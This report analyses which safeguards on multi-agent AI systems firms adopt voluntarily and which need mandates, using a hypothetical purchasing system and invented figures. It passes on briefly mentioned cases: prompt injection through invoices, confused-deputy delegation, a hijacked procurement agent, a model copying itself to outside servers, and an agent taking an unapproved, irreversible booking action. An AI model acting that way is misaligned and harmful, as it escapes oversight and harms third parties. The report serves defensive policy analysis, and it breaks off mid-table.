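# Which safeguards on multi-agent AI systems firms adopt voluntarily and which need mandates

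## What are the safeguards on a multi-agent system, and who decides whether to install them?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with software tools, so that it can plan, act and observe the results without a person directing each step. A multi-agent system is two or more agents that pass work, information or approvals to one another. Firms use agents to write software, answer customers and process documents, and are beginning to connect these agents to one another. Safeguards are the limits, records and checks that keep one agent's mistake, or an attacker's forged instruction, from growing into a loss. Some safeguards also make the system more reliable, more secure or cheaper to run, so firms have their own reason to install them. Others slow the system or turn business away, and mostly protect people outside the firm.

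### Agents and the companies behind them

Unlike a chatbot, an agent works in a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for Australia's industry department, divide the loop into three repeated steps: the model plans how to make progress, the software around it carries out an action, and the outcome returns to the model as new input. Engineers call that software the harness. Approval checkpoints can be built into the harness, so it can hold back a payment until someone approves it, whatever text the model has produced.

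IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, distinguishes two properties that safeguards can restrict. An agent's action-space is what it can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Its autonomy is how freely it can choose its own steps, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. For example, an agent that can only read files has a small action-space even if nobody watches it.

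Agents form a system once one agent's output can change what another does. A shared file is enough to link them, even if they never exchange messages. Two running copies of the same agent count as two agents. IMDA describes three common arrangements. Agents can work in sequence, each taking the previous one's output; a supervising agent can call on specialists; or a "swarm" of agents can work at the same time and hand tasks to one another as needed.

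Systems of deliberately connected agents are still uncommon. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups in mid-2026 and found that organisations had several agents but rarely linked them by design. The main exception was coding tools that split a job among temporary worker agents. They consulted few firms, and the market is changing fast, so the findings are a better guide to the general direction than to exact numbers.

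Several companies usually share control of a multi-agent system. The developer trains the underlying model or sells the agent product. The deployer uses the agents in its own business. Often a platform vendor also supplies the environment where the deployer assembles and runs its agents, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio or Amazon Bedrock Agents. One company can fill more than one of these roles. Where a vendor runs the agent on a firm's behalf, Reid and colleagues treat the two as jointly deploying a single agent. This fits how they divide control in practice, since the vendor maintains the model and the harness while the deployer decides which mailbox and bank account the agent can reach.

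Under Singapore's framework, organisations that deploy agents remain accountable for the agents' decisions and actions even though several companies are involved, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*, a trade-press summary of the first version.

### A purchasing system with five agents

A hypothetical mid-sized manufacturer buys parts and services from several hundred suppliers and uses five AI agents for the routine work of paying them. An invoice reader extracts the supplier, amount and bank details from each incoming invoice. An order matcher compares the invoice with the firm's purchase orders. A records agent maintains the supplier files, which contain addresses, bank accounts and payment terms. A payment preparer drafts each transfer, and a payment releaser sends it to the bank. The manufacturer is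 the deployer, one outside company developed the model, and another hosts the agents.

This is more than government security agencies currently advise. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which rules out releasing money.

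The system can go wrong even when all five agents can do their own tasks. Suppose a supplier sends a scanned invoice without an order number, and the invoice reader fills in a plausible one. The order matcher finds an open order under that number for a similar amount and reports a match. By the time the item reaches the payment preparer, nothing marks the number as a guess. Reid and colleagues call this a cascading reliability failure. They cite a study by Barrak of a chain with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they inherited.

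Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies share a digital environment. In mid-2025, one agent invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, when asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The equivalent in the purchasing system would be the records agent opening a supplier file because an invoice mentions the supplier, and the order matcher then treating that file as proof that the supplier is real. This single case shows that a false record can persist after people have corrected it, but not how often that happens.

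Failures in approvals can be harder to notice. The payment releaser is meant to check the payment preparer, but if its instructions are to release payments that are complete and matched, it will confirm only that every field has an entry and that a match is on file. Both are true in the example above, so it would release the payment. Running the two agents on the same model weakens the check further, since they are likely to miss the same errors. Even different models often make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation by Kim and others of more than 350 language models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

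A human reviewer at the end of the chain helps only if they have time to look. Checking 600 payments a day for thirty seconds each takes five hours without a break. Under that load, reviewers trust the automated output too much, tire, and begin to approve payments without thinking.

An attacker can exploit the same trust. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a firm gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the workflow, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every recorded action.

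The last failure is third-party harm, a loss to people who are neither the firm nor its customers. It involves no error and no attacker. Suppose the manufacturer instructs the order matcher to reject every discrepancy and the payment preparer to hold cash for as long as the contract allows. A two-person machine shop rounds the sales tax differently from the purchase order. The order matcher rejects its invoice three times, and each resubmission restarts a 60-day payment clock. Both agents have followed their instructions and the manufacturer has more cash, but the shop cannot pay its wages. Nobody thought to write fair treatment of small suppliers into any agent's task, because a human clerk would probably have phoned the shop.

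The machine shop is hypothetical, but experiments give the mechanism some support. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), constraints missing from the written sub-tasks tended to drop out, though the effect varied by model and task. A small real case involving a single agent appeared in August 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), relaying an ABC News report, described an AI assistant that booked gym classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it.

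### Twelve safeguards

Each of these failures has partial remedies. In the purchasing system they would look like this:

- Least privilege gives each agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The invoice reader can open the invoice mailbox but not the bank portal, and the payment releaser's credentials expire once a batch has gone out.
- Logging keeps a record of what each agent received, did and passed on, so that an investigator can trace a wrong payment back to the guessed order number. None of the five agents should be able to edit the record.
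- Context limits cap how much text, memory or shared history an agent carries from one step or task to the next. The order matcher starts each invoice afresh, so a mistake or a hidden instruction in Monday's batch has less chance of affecting Tuesday's.
- Structured handoffs replace free text between agents with a fixed form. If the order-number field is empty, the order matcher stops and asks for it.
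- Isolated workspaces keep each agent's files and running software apart. The invoice reader opens attachments from strangers, and a malicious one should not be able to reach the supplier files.
- Spending caps set the most that the system can pay out in one transfer, to one supplier or in one day.
- Human approval makes the system wait until a person accepts or rejects an action, such as a change to a supplier's bank account.
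- Separation of duties is the rule that whoever proposes a consequential action may not also approve it. The payment preparer cannot release payments, and the records agent cannot approve its own change to a bank account.
- Use of different models puts, say, the payment preparer and the payment releaser on models from two developers, which lowers the chance that both misread an invoice in the same way.
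- Rate limits cap how many payments, record changes or software calls an agent can make in an hour. A runaway loop or an attack then moves slowly enough for someone to notice.
- Whole-system testing runs the five agents together on trial invoices, including forged and contradictory ones, instead of testing each model alone. The testers repeat the runs, because the same starting point does not always lead to the same result.
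- Outside review brings in someone independent of the firm to examine the permissions, the logs and the test results.

Most of these safeguards vary in strength, which is hard to judge from their names. Human approval is the clearest example. At the strict end of IMDA's scale, a person reviews every action. At the next level, the agent needs approval at significant points, such as before any payment, and at the level below that, only at critical points, such as before a payment above a set amount. At the loose end, a person only observes and may audit the actions afterwards. A manufacturer that requires a signature above €50,000 and one that requires it above €500 can both claim to have human approval, but the machine shop's invoice might reach a person only under the €500 threshold. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale, so some threshold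 is unavoidable.

The Australian Signals Directorate suggests requiring approval from several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and from several agents and a person for high-stakes ones. It insists that designers or operators, rather than the agents, decide when a person must approve.

Safeguards also depend on one another. Separating the payment preparer from the payment releaser achieves little if both use the same login, because either could do the other's job and the log would not show which one had acted. Without a readable log, a human approver has to rely on the agents' summary. An approval step can also become less effective without anyone noticing, so Reid and colleagues propose adding known-bad items to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

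### Who holds the decision

The manufacturer can decide on some of the twelve safeguards alone. It sets its own spending caps, names the people who approve payments, chooses which systems each agent can reach and hires the outside reviewer. Other safeguards depend on what the developer and the platform vendor have built. The manufacturer cannot switch on structured handoffs if the product only passes free text between agents. Nor can it combine models from different developers if the platform supports only one developer's models, or log the messages between agents if the platform does not expose them. In these cases, the manufacturer can only choose among products or negotiate with a vendor that may have far larger customers.

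The layout of the five-country guidance reflects this division. It directs its design advice mainly to developers, its development advice to developers and vendors, and its deployment and operation advice to vendors and operators (roughly, deployers). Separation of duties appears under development, isolation and third-party review under deployment, and rate limits under operation. Least privilege appears under both design and operation, which makes sense because a developer can ship an agent with narrow permissions and a deployer in a hurry can then widen them. The firm in the agencies' procurement scenario granted broad access because it was in a hurry.

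All of this guidance is voluntary. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners make recommendations, and IMDA offers practices for organisations to consider. Reid and colleagues decline to prescribe specific controls, and leave the deploying organisation to weigh its exposure to risk against the cost and suitability of each one. The manufacturer will count a duplicate or stolen payment as part of that risk, but it will count the machine shop's unpaid wages only if something makes it do so. Which of the twelve safeguards will a firm install for its own reasons, and which only under a mandate? A mandate here means a requirement, set by a law, a regulator or an insurer, that carries a legal or contractual penalty.

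## When does a safeguard pay for the firm that installs it?

The manufacturer with the five purchasing agents can answer this for each safeguard with a sum. On one side are the losses the firm itself avoids and any savings, such as less time spent correcting errors. On the other are the running cost and the revenue the firm forgoes because the system works more slowly or turns business away, minus whatever it would have spent to earn that revenue. The firm installs the safeguard when

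losses the firm avoids + savings > running cost + revenue forgone.

People outside the firm may avoid losses too. Society as a whole gains when

losses the firm avoids + losses others avoid + savings > running cost + revenue forgone.

A safeguard is self-paying if it meets the firm's condition. It is revenue-costing if it fails that condition because the firm loses more in sales or speed than it gets back. There is a case for a mandate when a safeguard meets society's condition but not the firm's, as long as the mandate's own costs, such as inspections and paperwork, are smaller than the gain.

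Economists who study accident law compare the cost of care with the harm it prevents. In *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008), *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* is the harm. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* is as small as possible. A firm that must pay for all the harm faces the same total, so it chooses the amount of care that is best for society. A firm that expects to pay only a quarter of the harm stops spending when the last dollar of care saves it one dollar in expected liability, although that dollar still prevents four dollars of expected harm.

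### The purchasing system in figures

All the amounts in this example are invented. Scoped credentials, which limit each agent's login to the access it needs, cost the manufacturer $60,000 a year. They remove a 5% yearly chance of a $2 million theft, which saves the firm an expected $100,000 a year. The firm installs them without a mandate because its expected net gain is $40,000 a year.

Human approval of supplier changes and large payments costs $400,000 a year in labour and delay. It saves the firm $100,000 by catching some duplicate and diverted payments, and it saves outsiders $600,000. These outsiders are mostly suppliers whose money would have gone to the wrong account or got stuck, and the people those suppliers could not then pay. The firm would lose $300,000 a year by requiring approval, so it does not require it, and society misses a net gain of $300,000 a year.

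A stricter rule might require someone to check every remaining payment as well. Suppose this costs another $900,000 and saves the firm $20,000 and outsiders $150,000. The firm would rightly refuse, because the rule costs far more than the $170,000 it saves in total.

| Safeguard (yearly, invented figures) | Cost to the firm | Losses the firm avoids | Losses others avoid | Result for the firm | Result for society |
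|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoped credentials | $60,000 | $100,000 | not counted | +$40,000 | at least +$40,000 |
| Human approval of supplier changes and large payments | $400,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 | −$300,000 | +$300,000 |
| Human approval of every other payment too | $900,000 | $20,000 | $150,000 | −$880,000 | −$730,000 |

Only human approval of supplier changes and large payments is a candidate for a mandate. If enforcement, meaning inspections and record-keeping, costs $100,000 per firm, $200,000 of the gain is left. A regulator will rarely know the outsiders' losses precisely, but at that enforcement cost it only needs to know that approval saves outsiders more than $400,000 for the mandate to be worth having.

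### Who is hurt

The firm ignores the $600,000 in harm because it falls on third parties. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, separates product accidents, which hurt a firm's customers, from non-product accidents, which hurt anyone else. An example of the first is a coding agent that puts a bug into a customer's main platform and shuts it down, and an example of the second is a model still in testing that copies itself to outside servers and commits cybercrimes against strangers.

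Markets give firms some incentive to avoid harming their customers. As Shavell explains, customers who know that a product is risky will pay less for it, so the seller loses money even if nobody sues. If customers knew the risks perfectly, liability would add no further incentive. The market incentive is missing when the harm falls on people who don't buy the product, such as a pedestrian hit by a car or a family that lives beside a factory but buys nothing it makes.

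One accident can harm both a developer's customers and people who have no dealings with the developer. Suppose an AI agent that releases a manufacturer's payments sends a machine shop's money to a thief. The manufacturer, as a customer of the agent's developer, can demand a refund or switch products. The unpaid machine shop has a contract only with the manufacturer. A large supplier in its position could charge the manufacturer more for slow payment or stop delivering. A two-person shop that depends on the order probably could not, and its employees have no contract with the manufacturer.

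Customers also can't punish a seller for a danger they can't see. In the economic models that Trout reviews, the less customers can see of a product's safety, the further care tends to fall below the efficient level. A firm choosing between two payment agents can compare their speed and price in an afternoon, but it will have much more trouble finding out how often each would pay a forged invoice. A seller's reputation partly makes up for this, though less so as competition increases. Warranties and outside certification can also help.

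According to Trout's review, markets do not always make products too dangerous. When products are close substitutes, sellers may even spend too much on safety to win customers from one another. Some empirical studies find that stricter liability had little effect on product safety. Trout gives liability a much larger role when the harm falls on strangers, because customers don't press firms to prevent it.

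### Why a firm may still underspend

A law that makes the manufacturer compensate its suppliers would make part of the $600,000 a cost to the manufacturer itself. But a firm that could not pay the full damages a court might award is judgment-proof, so liability only partly deters it.

Suppose a firm with $5 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $40 million of harm. The expected harm is $400,000 a year, but the firm can lose no more than its assets, so its own expected loss is only $50,000. A safeguard that removed the risk would be worthwhile for society if it cost $100,000 a year, but the firm would spend twice what it saved. Shavell considers the problem substantial because firms often cause harm well beyond their assets. Trout cites strong evidence of the effect from studies of environmental damage.

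Trout also asks which AI developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for a single company. Based on their 2025 finances, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could, startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI's position was unclear. Those finances change quickly, and a deployer such as the manufacturer would face smaller claims but also have far fewer assets. Limited assets can also encourage care, because a firm close to insolvency may spend freely on precautions with money that would otherwise go to its victims. This effect matters little for very rare accidents, where the firm will most likely never have to pay.

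Competition for market share raises the revenue a firm forgoes by installing a safeguard. If a competitor's agents confirm orders in seconds, every hour spent waiting for approval may lose the firm customers. When an early lead is valuable, firms invest in whatever wins the most business, and they neglect safety if it wins less. In a model by Evans and Gilpatric that Trout describes, a firm more worried about going bankrupt through poor sales takes too little care, while one more worried about lawsuits may take too much. Empirical studies have linked low operating margins to less safe products and more workplace injuries. The evidence on competition itself is weaker. An early study found that more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted it.

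Optimism about rare losses is a separate problem because it leads a firm to miscalculate whether a safeguard would pay for itself. People often treat a very small probability as zero, or accept that a risk exists but assume theirs is below average. Trout finds the same biases among managers, who may also change jobs before a rare accident happens. Older firms in industries that have already had a disaster tend to judge these risks better.

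In the purchasing system, suppose the managers believe the chance of the $2 million theft is 1% when it is actually 5%. Scoped credentials then seem to save $20,000 and cost $60,000, so the managers turn down a safeguard that would have left the firm $40,000 better off on average. Low adoption therefore does not prove that a safeguard is a bad deal for the firm. Better information could change the managers' minds without a mandate.

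### When regulation is better than liability

When a firm doesn't count harm to others in deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost, the law can make the firm pay for the harm afterwards or require the safeguard beforehand. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) compares the two approaches on four grounds: whether the firm or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

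In the purchasing system, liability has an advantage over regulation because the manufacturer knows which suppliers often change banks and which payments are unusual, and can use that knowledge to choose its own safeguards. A regulator would have to write one rule for thousands of firms it knows much less about. The advantage would shrink if agents failed in ways that a regulator could see across many firms but a single firm could not.

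The low chance of a lawsuit favors regulation. The machine shop would have to discover that an agent had wrongly rejected its invoice, then pay a lawyer, possibly more than the invoice is worth. Shavell gives an extreme case in which a firm could certainly prevent a harm by spending one-hundredth of its value on care, but takes no care because suing costs more than the harm and so nobody sues. Regulation also has an advantage where the firm could not pay damages, because an inspector can require a safeguard before any harm occurs.

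Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, since courts are needed only after something has gone wrong, while inspectors have to visit careful and careless firms alike. But lawsuits are expensive, and Shavell cites estimates that administering the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

Regulation is therefore most attractive for small losses spread over many suppliers who would never sue, while liability is better suited to a large loss that a solvent firm clearly caused. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that neither is always better and that combining them generally helps, because regulators lack perfect information and liability weakens when firms escape suits or cannot pay. For the manufacturer, the law could require an approval step for changes to bank accounts and impose liability for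 losses that the step does not prevent.

### What competition does in a formal model

Firms may spend a good deal on safety without regulation if accidents lose them business. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine.

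The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each agency then negotiates its fee with the provider, decides how much extra safety training to do itself, and chooses how much to sell. An agency's cost per sale is *a* + *b*/*N*ᵝ, where *a* is the cost that would remain with perfect training, *b* is the extra accident cost that training can reduce, and *N* is the effective amount of safety training by the provider and the agency combined. A higher β means accidents fall faster as training increases.

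Competition raises safety spending in this model because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can win customers from the others. Since part of its gain is their loss, it has more reason to invest than the industry as a whole does. In Tsoy's formulas, an agency gains (2 + γ(*m* − 2))/(2 − γ) times as much from a small cut in costs as the industry does, where *m* is the number of agencies and γ runs from 0, for unrelated services, to 1, for interchangeable ones. With five agencies and γ at 0.5, the ratio is about 2.3. If β is 1, the agencies then aim for about one and a half times the safety training that would maximise their joint profit.

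However, adding competitors does not necessarily make the chatbots safer. Each agency sells less, so it earns less from any training it pays for and chooses to pay for less. Trout describes the same effect for safety research with a large fixed cost. Total training can rise again when there are many agencies, because the provider collects fees from all of them and has more to gain from a safer model.

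The provider may still spend too little on training, because training helps every agency but the provider recovers only part of that value when it negotiates with each one separately. The agencies would be better off if they all paid for more training, but no single agency has enough reason to pay for the benefit to the others.

Tsoy then considers what a regulator could do:

- Minimum safety levels for the agencies have no effect if they are below what the agencies already choose. Above that point they raise spending, but if they are too strict the agencies stop using the model.
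- Audits that hold the provider to a minimum never reduce total safety training. Moderate ones also raise the industry's profit while the agencies are paying for training of their own, because they make up for the provider's underspending. Very strict ones could drive the provider out of the market.
- Fines make accidents more expensive, so firms spend more on preventing them. They also reduce profits and could slow adoption.
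- Subsidies raise both safety spending and profits, at public expense. A subsidy to the agencies works while they are still doing some of the training. Once the provider does all of it, the subsidy has to go to the provider.

Shifting existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on. These results assume perfect enforcement and depend on how Tsoy models costs and bargaining. In a simpler model by Laufer and colleagues, with one provider and one firm, weak regulation can reduce safety spending.

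We can infer little about the machine shop from the model. Accidents affect the agencies' decisions only through their reputations and fines, so harm to strangers counts only if customers care about it or a regulator fines the agencies for it. An extended version adds harm to consumers but still leaves out everyone else. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic accidents and assumes that the firms are alike and that no firm can use AI to drive out the rest. In the model, safety comes from extra training, which never makes the product less useful, whereas human approval slows the purchasing system. Tsoy's result is a reason to expect competing firms to work on failures that their customers notice, but not a reason to expect them to accept slower payments to protect other people.

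### The same safeguard in different firms

Whether a safeguard pays depends on where a firm uses it. Human approval is expensive for the manufacturer because it has several hundred suppliers. A shipbuilder that makes forty very large payments a month might spend $30,000 on human approval and avoid $200,000 of its own losses, so it would need no mandate. A bakery whose two agents can spend at most $500 a day would waste $60,000 on scoped credentials. A law requiring both safeguards at every firm would be unnecessary for the shipbuilder and harmful to the bakery, which is a reason to tie requirements to the size of the possible loss.

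Forgone revenue may overstate the cost to society, because what one firm loses may go to someone else. Suppose $100,000 of the manufacturer's $400,000 consists of early-payment discounts it misses while invoices wait for approval. The suppliers keep that money, so the cost to society is $300,000, and the gain from human approval rises from $300,000 to $400,000.

Sales lost to a competitor are also largely a transfer. Society loses only to the extent that the competitor's product is worse or costs more to make. But if the competitor has no approval step, it will cause some of the same harm when it fills those orders, and outsiders will avoid less than $600,000 in harm. If nobody makes the sale, society can lose more than the firm's profit, because the customer may have valued the product at more than its price.

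A mandate can reduce the revenue a firm loses by adding a safeguard. If every competitor must add the same approval step, customers cannot avoid the delay by switching firms. A firm that estimates a safeguard's cost while its competitors are free to omit it will therefore tend to overestimate the cost under a common rule.

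## Which safeguards pay for themselves, and up to what strictness?

A firm that installs a safeguard also has to decide how strict to make it. The manufacturer could give each of its five purchasing agents a login that works all year, or one that expires after a single invoice. The firm gains from each increase in strictness only if the extra saving is larger than the extra cost.

In this hypothetical example, scoped credentials cost the manufacturer $60,000 a year and save it $100,000. The firm could tighten them by making the logins expire after each batch of payments, and tighten them further by issuing a new login for every invoice.

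| Access rule (yearly, invented figures) | Added cost | Added saving for the firm | Firm's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One limited login per agent | $60,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Logins also expire after each batch | $25,000 | $35,000 | $50,000 |
| New login for every invoice | $55,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |

The manufacturer is $10,000 a year better off under the strictest rule than with no limits, but $40,000 a year worse off than under the batch rule. A firm can therefore favour least privilege but refuse its strictest form.

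### Least privilege

To apply least privilege, the manufacturer first gives each agent its own identity, so that no agent uses an employee's login. It then lists the files and actions each task needs and grants only those. When an agent tries to act, software outside the model checks the request against the list. A forged instruction hidden in an invoice might make the invoice reader attempt a transfer, but the bank portal would block it.

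Restricting an agent's access saves the firm money by limiting the damage the agent can do. The restriction works whether an attacker has hijacked the agent or the model has made a mistake, so the firm doesn't have to predict which will happen.

Narrow logins leave a gap if agents can ask one another for help. Reid and colleagues use the security term "confused deputy" for an agent that uses its own permissions to carry out a request from an agent that lacks them. The invoice reader cannot edit supplier files, but it can ask the records agent to enter a new bank account, and the records agent may treat the message as a legitimate instruction. Developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever is prompting them. Reid and colleagues suggest passing on less authority at each delegation and checking every sensitive action when it happens. They also want helper agents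 to shut down with the agent that started them, because they can otherwise keep running unseen.

Narrow permissions take engineering time and block some legitimate work. Suppose two suppliers merge and the records agent needs to combine their files. If nobody foresaw the task, the agent has no permission to delete the old file, and the job waits for an engineer. Stricter rules cause more of these delays, and tired staff may respond by granting temporary broad access and forgetting to withdraw it. Narrow permissions add little burden to routine payments but a lot to open-ended work such as research, where nobody knows beforehand which sources the agent will need.

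A sensible firm will therefore vary the strictness by permission. Expiring, single-task access is worth the trouble for releasing money, but hardly for reading a parts catalogue. The manufacturer will probably spend less on narrowing access to the supplier files than the suppliers would want, because if a thief copies several hundred suppliers' bank details, the suppliers may lose more than the manufacturer.

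### Logging

In a useful log, every running agent has its own identifier, and every job keeps the same number as it passes from agent to agent. The log records every tool call, its result, and the messages between agents.

Reid and colleagues would also record what each agent inferred from its input. In the case of the invoice without an order number, this record might show that the invoice reader had made the number up, while a log of messages would show only that the order matcher received one. The record of inferences might also be misleading, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what it then does.

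A common record lets a firm debug faster. Without one, an engineer has to reconstruct events from five agents' separate histories. Reading a common record still takes time. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six experts each spent over 20 hours studying 150 records of multi-agent runs, or at least 48 minutes of expert time per record. The records averaged more than 15,000 lines each. The researchers then had a language model, OpenAI's o1, label the failures. It agreed with the experts on 94% of labels but missed about a quarter of the failures they had marked. A firm can use such a tool to find common faults cheaply, but relying on it for a disputed payment would be unwise.

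Some failures have no faulty step to find because the harm comes from many actions that were each reasonable. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation. The machine shop's unpaid invoice is close to that, since a complete log would show only agents following their instructions.

Apart from any legal duty to keep records, the manufacturer has little use for a log beyond what its engineers need. It gets most of the debugging value in the first weeks, whereas a supplier may discover a loss years later. Stricter versions add features that mainly help outsiders:

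- A complete log covers routine successes as well as errors, which lets an outsider check how the system treats small suppliers in general.
- A tamper-evident log makes later edits visible. One method is to store with each entry a short code computed from all the entries before it, so that changing an old entry breaks every later code.
- A readable log explains the agents' identifiers and shorthand to someone who has never seen the system.

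The firm does benefit from these features. Tamper evidence can expose an employee who covers up a theft, and a good record can clear the firm of blame or prove that the vendor's software was at fault. But the same record can also show that the firm was at fault. Suing would be much cheaper for the machine shop if a court could order the manufacturer to hand over a clear account of all three rejections. A firm that expects to be at fault more often than wronged has a reason to log less or delete its logs sooner.

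Keeping logs longer benefits outsiders but also puts them at risk, because the logs contain suppliers' bank details and correspondence. Each extra year of storage increases the amount of data a thief could steal.

### Context limits

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the harness resends the job's history at every step, and the firm pays for the model to read it again. If each step adds *s* tokens (the word fragments used to measure and price text), the model reads *s* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over *n* steps. At 1,000 tokens per step, a 40-step job takes 820,000 tokens. Capping the history at 10,000 tokens cuts this to 355,000, a saving of 57%, though any provider discount for repeated text would reduce the saving.

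*CORVUS* (2026), a proposal for managing the context of coding agents, describes three ways to apply a cap: keeping only the most recent turns, leaving out old tool results that seem irrelevant, and having a model replace the history with a summary.

Shorter contexts can also make agents more accurate. In *When Refusals Fail* (2025), models with advertised limits of one or two million tokens did much worse on agent tasks when researchers padded the context to 100,000 tokens. The rate at which models refused harmful requests also changed unpredictably as the context grew, so a cap on context length that a firm adopts for accuracy may protect other people too.

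Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, tested what happens as the cap gets tighter. They gave open models difficult questions that required many web searches. Without a cap, the models often gave up or offered an answer they were unsure of, long before they had filled their context. Telling them to keep searching made almost no difference, apparently because the record of failed attempts was still in front of them. The researchers then had the model summarise its history whenever it reached a set length. These are the results for one model, Qwen3.5, on a set of 100 questions:

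| Cap on history (tokens) | Tool calls per question | Correct answers | Gave up or gave an unsure wrong answer | No answer before the limit on turns or context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0.0% |
| 64,000 | 41.7 | 45.0% | 20.2% | 16.0% |
| 48,000 | 50.6 | 45.2% | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| 32,000 | 57.7 | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% |

The loosest cap, 64,000 tokens, raised accuracy by ten percentage points and added 20 tool calls per question. Halving the cap to 32,000 added another 16 calls and 1.6 points, which is less than the variation between repeated runs at 64,000. A firm that pays for each search would probably stop at 64,000. A cap doesn't guarantee a lower bill, since the agent reads less at each step but takes more steps.

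In other kinds of work, cutting the context makes agents less likely to succeed. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on tasks such as tracking several account balances through a series of transactions. Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36% with the full history and by about 50% with a shortened one. Mittal concludes that the number of dependent steps, rather than the length of the text, causes most of the decline. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will get 20 steps in a row right only 67% of the time, however short its context. The tasks were synthetic and most of the models were small or old, so the exact rates may not carry over to current systems.

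The two results are compatible if the effect of a cap depends on which text it removes. In Xia and colleagues' experiment, much of the removed text was a record of dead ends, whereas Mittal's agents lost earlier working that they still needed. The order matcher can safely discard yesterday's unrelated invoices, but if a supplier delivers one order in four parts, it has to keep the records of the first three.

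Agents in multi-agent systems often receive text they never use, which gives firms a further reason to limit context. *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports that five-agent systems for reviewing software code used 42,000 to 71,000 tokens per run, of which 29–38% was context that the receiving agent did not act on. In *Brain-Inspired Graph Multi-Agent Systems for LLM Reasoning* (2026), only about half of all tokens were used to work on the puzzle itself, and the rest were used to design the team and route messages.

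*PACE* (2026) gives a formula for how many tokens this overhead leaves for each call. If *K* agents talk for *T* rounds on a total budget of *B* tokens, and instructions and message histories take up *C* tokens, each call has (*B* − *C*)/(*K* × *T*) tokens left. With a budget of 100,000, five agents, four rounds and 30,000 tokens of overhead, that is 3,500 per call. A single agent with 6,000 tokens of overhead would have 94,000. *PACE* cites a comparison by Tran and Kiela in which single agents did at least as well as groups of debating agents with the same number of reasoning tokens.

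Dividing a job among agents can also save tokens, if each agent sees only its own part. In the *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single-agent runs used about 121,000 tokens on average, nearly twice as many as multi-agent runs, though the multi-agent runs took longer to finish. The two groups had different tasks, so this isn't a direct comparison. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) found that dividing the work also saved time, with a team of small agents using compact prompts answering in 7.9 seconds, compared with 21.8 seconds for one agent of the same size that reread its whole history.

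The strictest context limit, wiping all memory between tasks, would stop agents from building up shared aims or habits that nobody gave them. Reid and colleagues describe how agents that adapt to one another can gradually shift the working meaning of an instruction away from what its author intended. For example, the order matcher and payment preparer might come to treat rejected invoices as a success because rejections preserve cash, a habit that could not grow if they started afresh each day.

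But the firm would also lose what its agents had usefully learned. If a clerk has told the order matcher that the machine shop rounds its sales tax differently and that this is harmless, wiping the memory brings the rejections back, which would hurt the shop more than the manufacturer. As a compromise, the firm could wipe everything except a short list of lessons that a person has approved. Reviewing the lessons takes staff time, so this is attractive to the firm only if they are worth more than that time.

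### Structured handoffs

Because a structured handoff has fixed fields, ordinary software can check it before the receiving agent starts work, and send it back if something is missing.

Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a travel assistant. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney and two nights near a conference venue. The chatbot passes the request in plain text to a booking agent, which assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form instead, the fields for departure airport and cabin class would be empty, so the booking agent would stop and have the chatbot ask the contractor. The form takes a few lines of software and saves the firm a wasted fare.

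The example is invented, but Cemri and colleagues collected data on such failures from 1,642 records of seven multi-agent systems working on programming, mathematics and general office tasks. They read the first 150 records closely and identified 14 kinds of failure. Three experts then labelled samples independently and revised the definitions until they largely agreed, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model labelled the full collection. The shares below are percentages of all failures, so they don't show how many runs failed.

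| Group | Share of failures | Largest kinds within it |
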